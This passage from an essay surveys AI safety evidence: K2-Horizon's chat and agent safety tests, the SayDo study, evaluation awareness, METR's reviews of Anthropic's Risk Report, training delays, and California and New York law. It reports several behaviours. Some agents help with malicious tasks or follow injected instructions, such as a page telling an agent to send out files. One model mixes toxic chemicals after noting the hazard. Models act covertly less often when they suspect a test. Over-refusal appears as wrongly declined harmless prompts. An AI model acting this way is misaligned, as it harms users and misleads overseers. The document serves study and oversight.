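Jiaming Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuned models have a general tendency to return towards what they learned in pre-training, which they call elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Suppose a model has learned from a pre-training set $D_1$ and a much smaller alignment set $D_2$, and someone trains it further on a little new data. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the resulting changes in how well the model compresses each set, the theory predicts roughly

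$$\frac{|\Delta_2|}{|\Delta_1|} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

Under this theory, new training disturbs behaviour learned from a smaller dataset more than behaviour learned from a larger one. The K2-Horizon flagship's pre-training used about 46 times as many tokens as its supervised fine-tuning, so new training would disturb the fine-tuned behaviour about 46 times as much as the behaviour learned in pre-training. The theory rests on simplified assumptions, so the number should not be taken literally.

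The experiments support the direction of the effect. In one, the team fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on fewer examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster during the second round of fine-tuning. Scores also fell faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training. In another experiment, training a model back towards an earlier checkpoint was easier than training it forward to a later one.

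A model's weights change only in training, so it does not drift back on its own. The models tested were small, with up to 13 billion parameters, and their alignment training was light compared with the hundreds of billions of tokens that developers now use. If the result holds at that scale, it supports teaching more of the desired behaviour during pre-training and mid-training.

### What K2-Horizon's safety tests found

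The K2 Team tracked its models' abilities at many checkpoints, but *K2-Horizon* reports safety results only for the six finished models, so the results do not show at which stage a weakness appeared. Because the intermediate checkpoints are public, other researchers could run the same tests on them to find out.

The chat suite contains 88 tasks and 16,458 prompts, and GPT-5.6 Terra judged the answers. The flagship scored 0.976 on refusing plainly harmful requests, and even the 0.9-billion-parameter model scored 0.873. The flagship was weaker at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It wrongly declined about half of the prompts in two difficult tests of over-refusal, and it scored 0.760 on refusing to assist cyberattacks. The prompts were fixed, so an attacker who adapts to each answer would probably succeed more often than these prompts did.

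The agent suite put models in sandboxes with a browser, files and a command line, and 254 of its 311 tasks were malicious. In some of these the user asked for harm directly, while in others the user's request was innocent but a web page or file contained harmful instructions, an attack called indirect prompt injection. For example, an agent updating our museum's tide table might open a page containing instructions to send the curator's files to a stranger. The table gives the share of malicious tasks in which the agent provided no usable help towards the harm, and the share of harmless tasks it completed. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

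| Tasks | K2-Horizon flagship | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct malicious requests (194) | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Indirect prompt injection (40) | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| All malicious tasks (254) | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| Harmless tasks completed (57) | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

The flagship thus gave usable help in about 42% of malicious tasks, although in chat it refused almost every plainly harmful request. It fully refused only 30% of direct requests to do harm through the file system, compared with 85% for GLM-5.2. This gap suggests that better training could fix much of the problem. Larger size did not help much, since all six K2-Horizon models were weak at refusing to run malicious code. The 32-billion-parameter model matched the flagship's overall safety score but completed only 66.7% of the harmless tasks,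 so it may have avoided some harm simply because it failed to complete harmful tasks.

The K2 Team ran each task once, and some categories have so few tasks that a single one can change the score by several points. But the overall gap between chat and action is large. The team advises against letting any of the models work unattended or with broad permissions.

*SayDo* (2026) found a similar gap in frontier models that control a simulated robot or answer a single request. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. The figure was 90% for single requests and 55% for longer robot tasks, where the software that classified the episodes had access to less of the model's output. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that mixing two chemicals would release a toxic gas, mixed them anyway and planned to mention the danger in its final report. These models could already recognise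 the hazard, so teaching them more about hazards would not be enough.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Schoen and colleagues found direct evidence of this in their work on deception. After training, their models mentioned being tested more often. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and let the model continue, and rarer when they added such remarks. Some of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

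A low rate of misbehaviour in a test is good news, since a model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test is clearly worse. But the test rate is not a reliable estimate of the rate in real use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training has made its models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. Tests that closely resemble real work, and monitoring after release, avoid part of the problem.

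### An outside review of Anthropic's evidence

Before releasing a model, a developer has to combine such results into a judgement about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less severe misalignment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests without the company detecting it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

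METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm as of July was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

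If models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, that reassurance does not extend to a much stronger model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

The October review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Pre-release reviews also depend heavily on the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1's system card, the document Anthropic published with the model, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research but not its alignment. METR relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic, and had ten working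 days to run a few tests of its own.

### Waiting between stages

A developer that doubts its safety evidence can wait before starting the next stage. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed reinforcement learning in 2026 after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Both Amodei and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no incident had prompted the delay.

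Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic aims to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated how much time these measures would add. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimates.

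| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until full automation of AI research, 4 weeks until automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The pre-training delay adds so little because Anthropic's other research continues during it, whereas a wait applies again to each new model. The estimates for both waits assume that the waits remain in place throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and all these numbers depend on an uncertain model of how AI speeds up its own development.

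A delay's length is also only one measure of its value. The start of pre-training is the last convenient time to change the data a model is trained on from the beginning, for example by adjusting the filters for dangerous knowledge. Six weeks of that work could matter more than the forecast implies, but Anthropic has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway.

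Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, along with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

### What developers must publish

Current state laws require less than that. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

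New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can lead to a fine of up to $1 million.

California's law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving compute from one stage to another. The K2-Horizon flagship gave usable help in two-fifths of malicious agent tasks, but it is far below the threshold because its pre-training used only about 2% of that amount.
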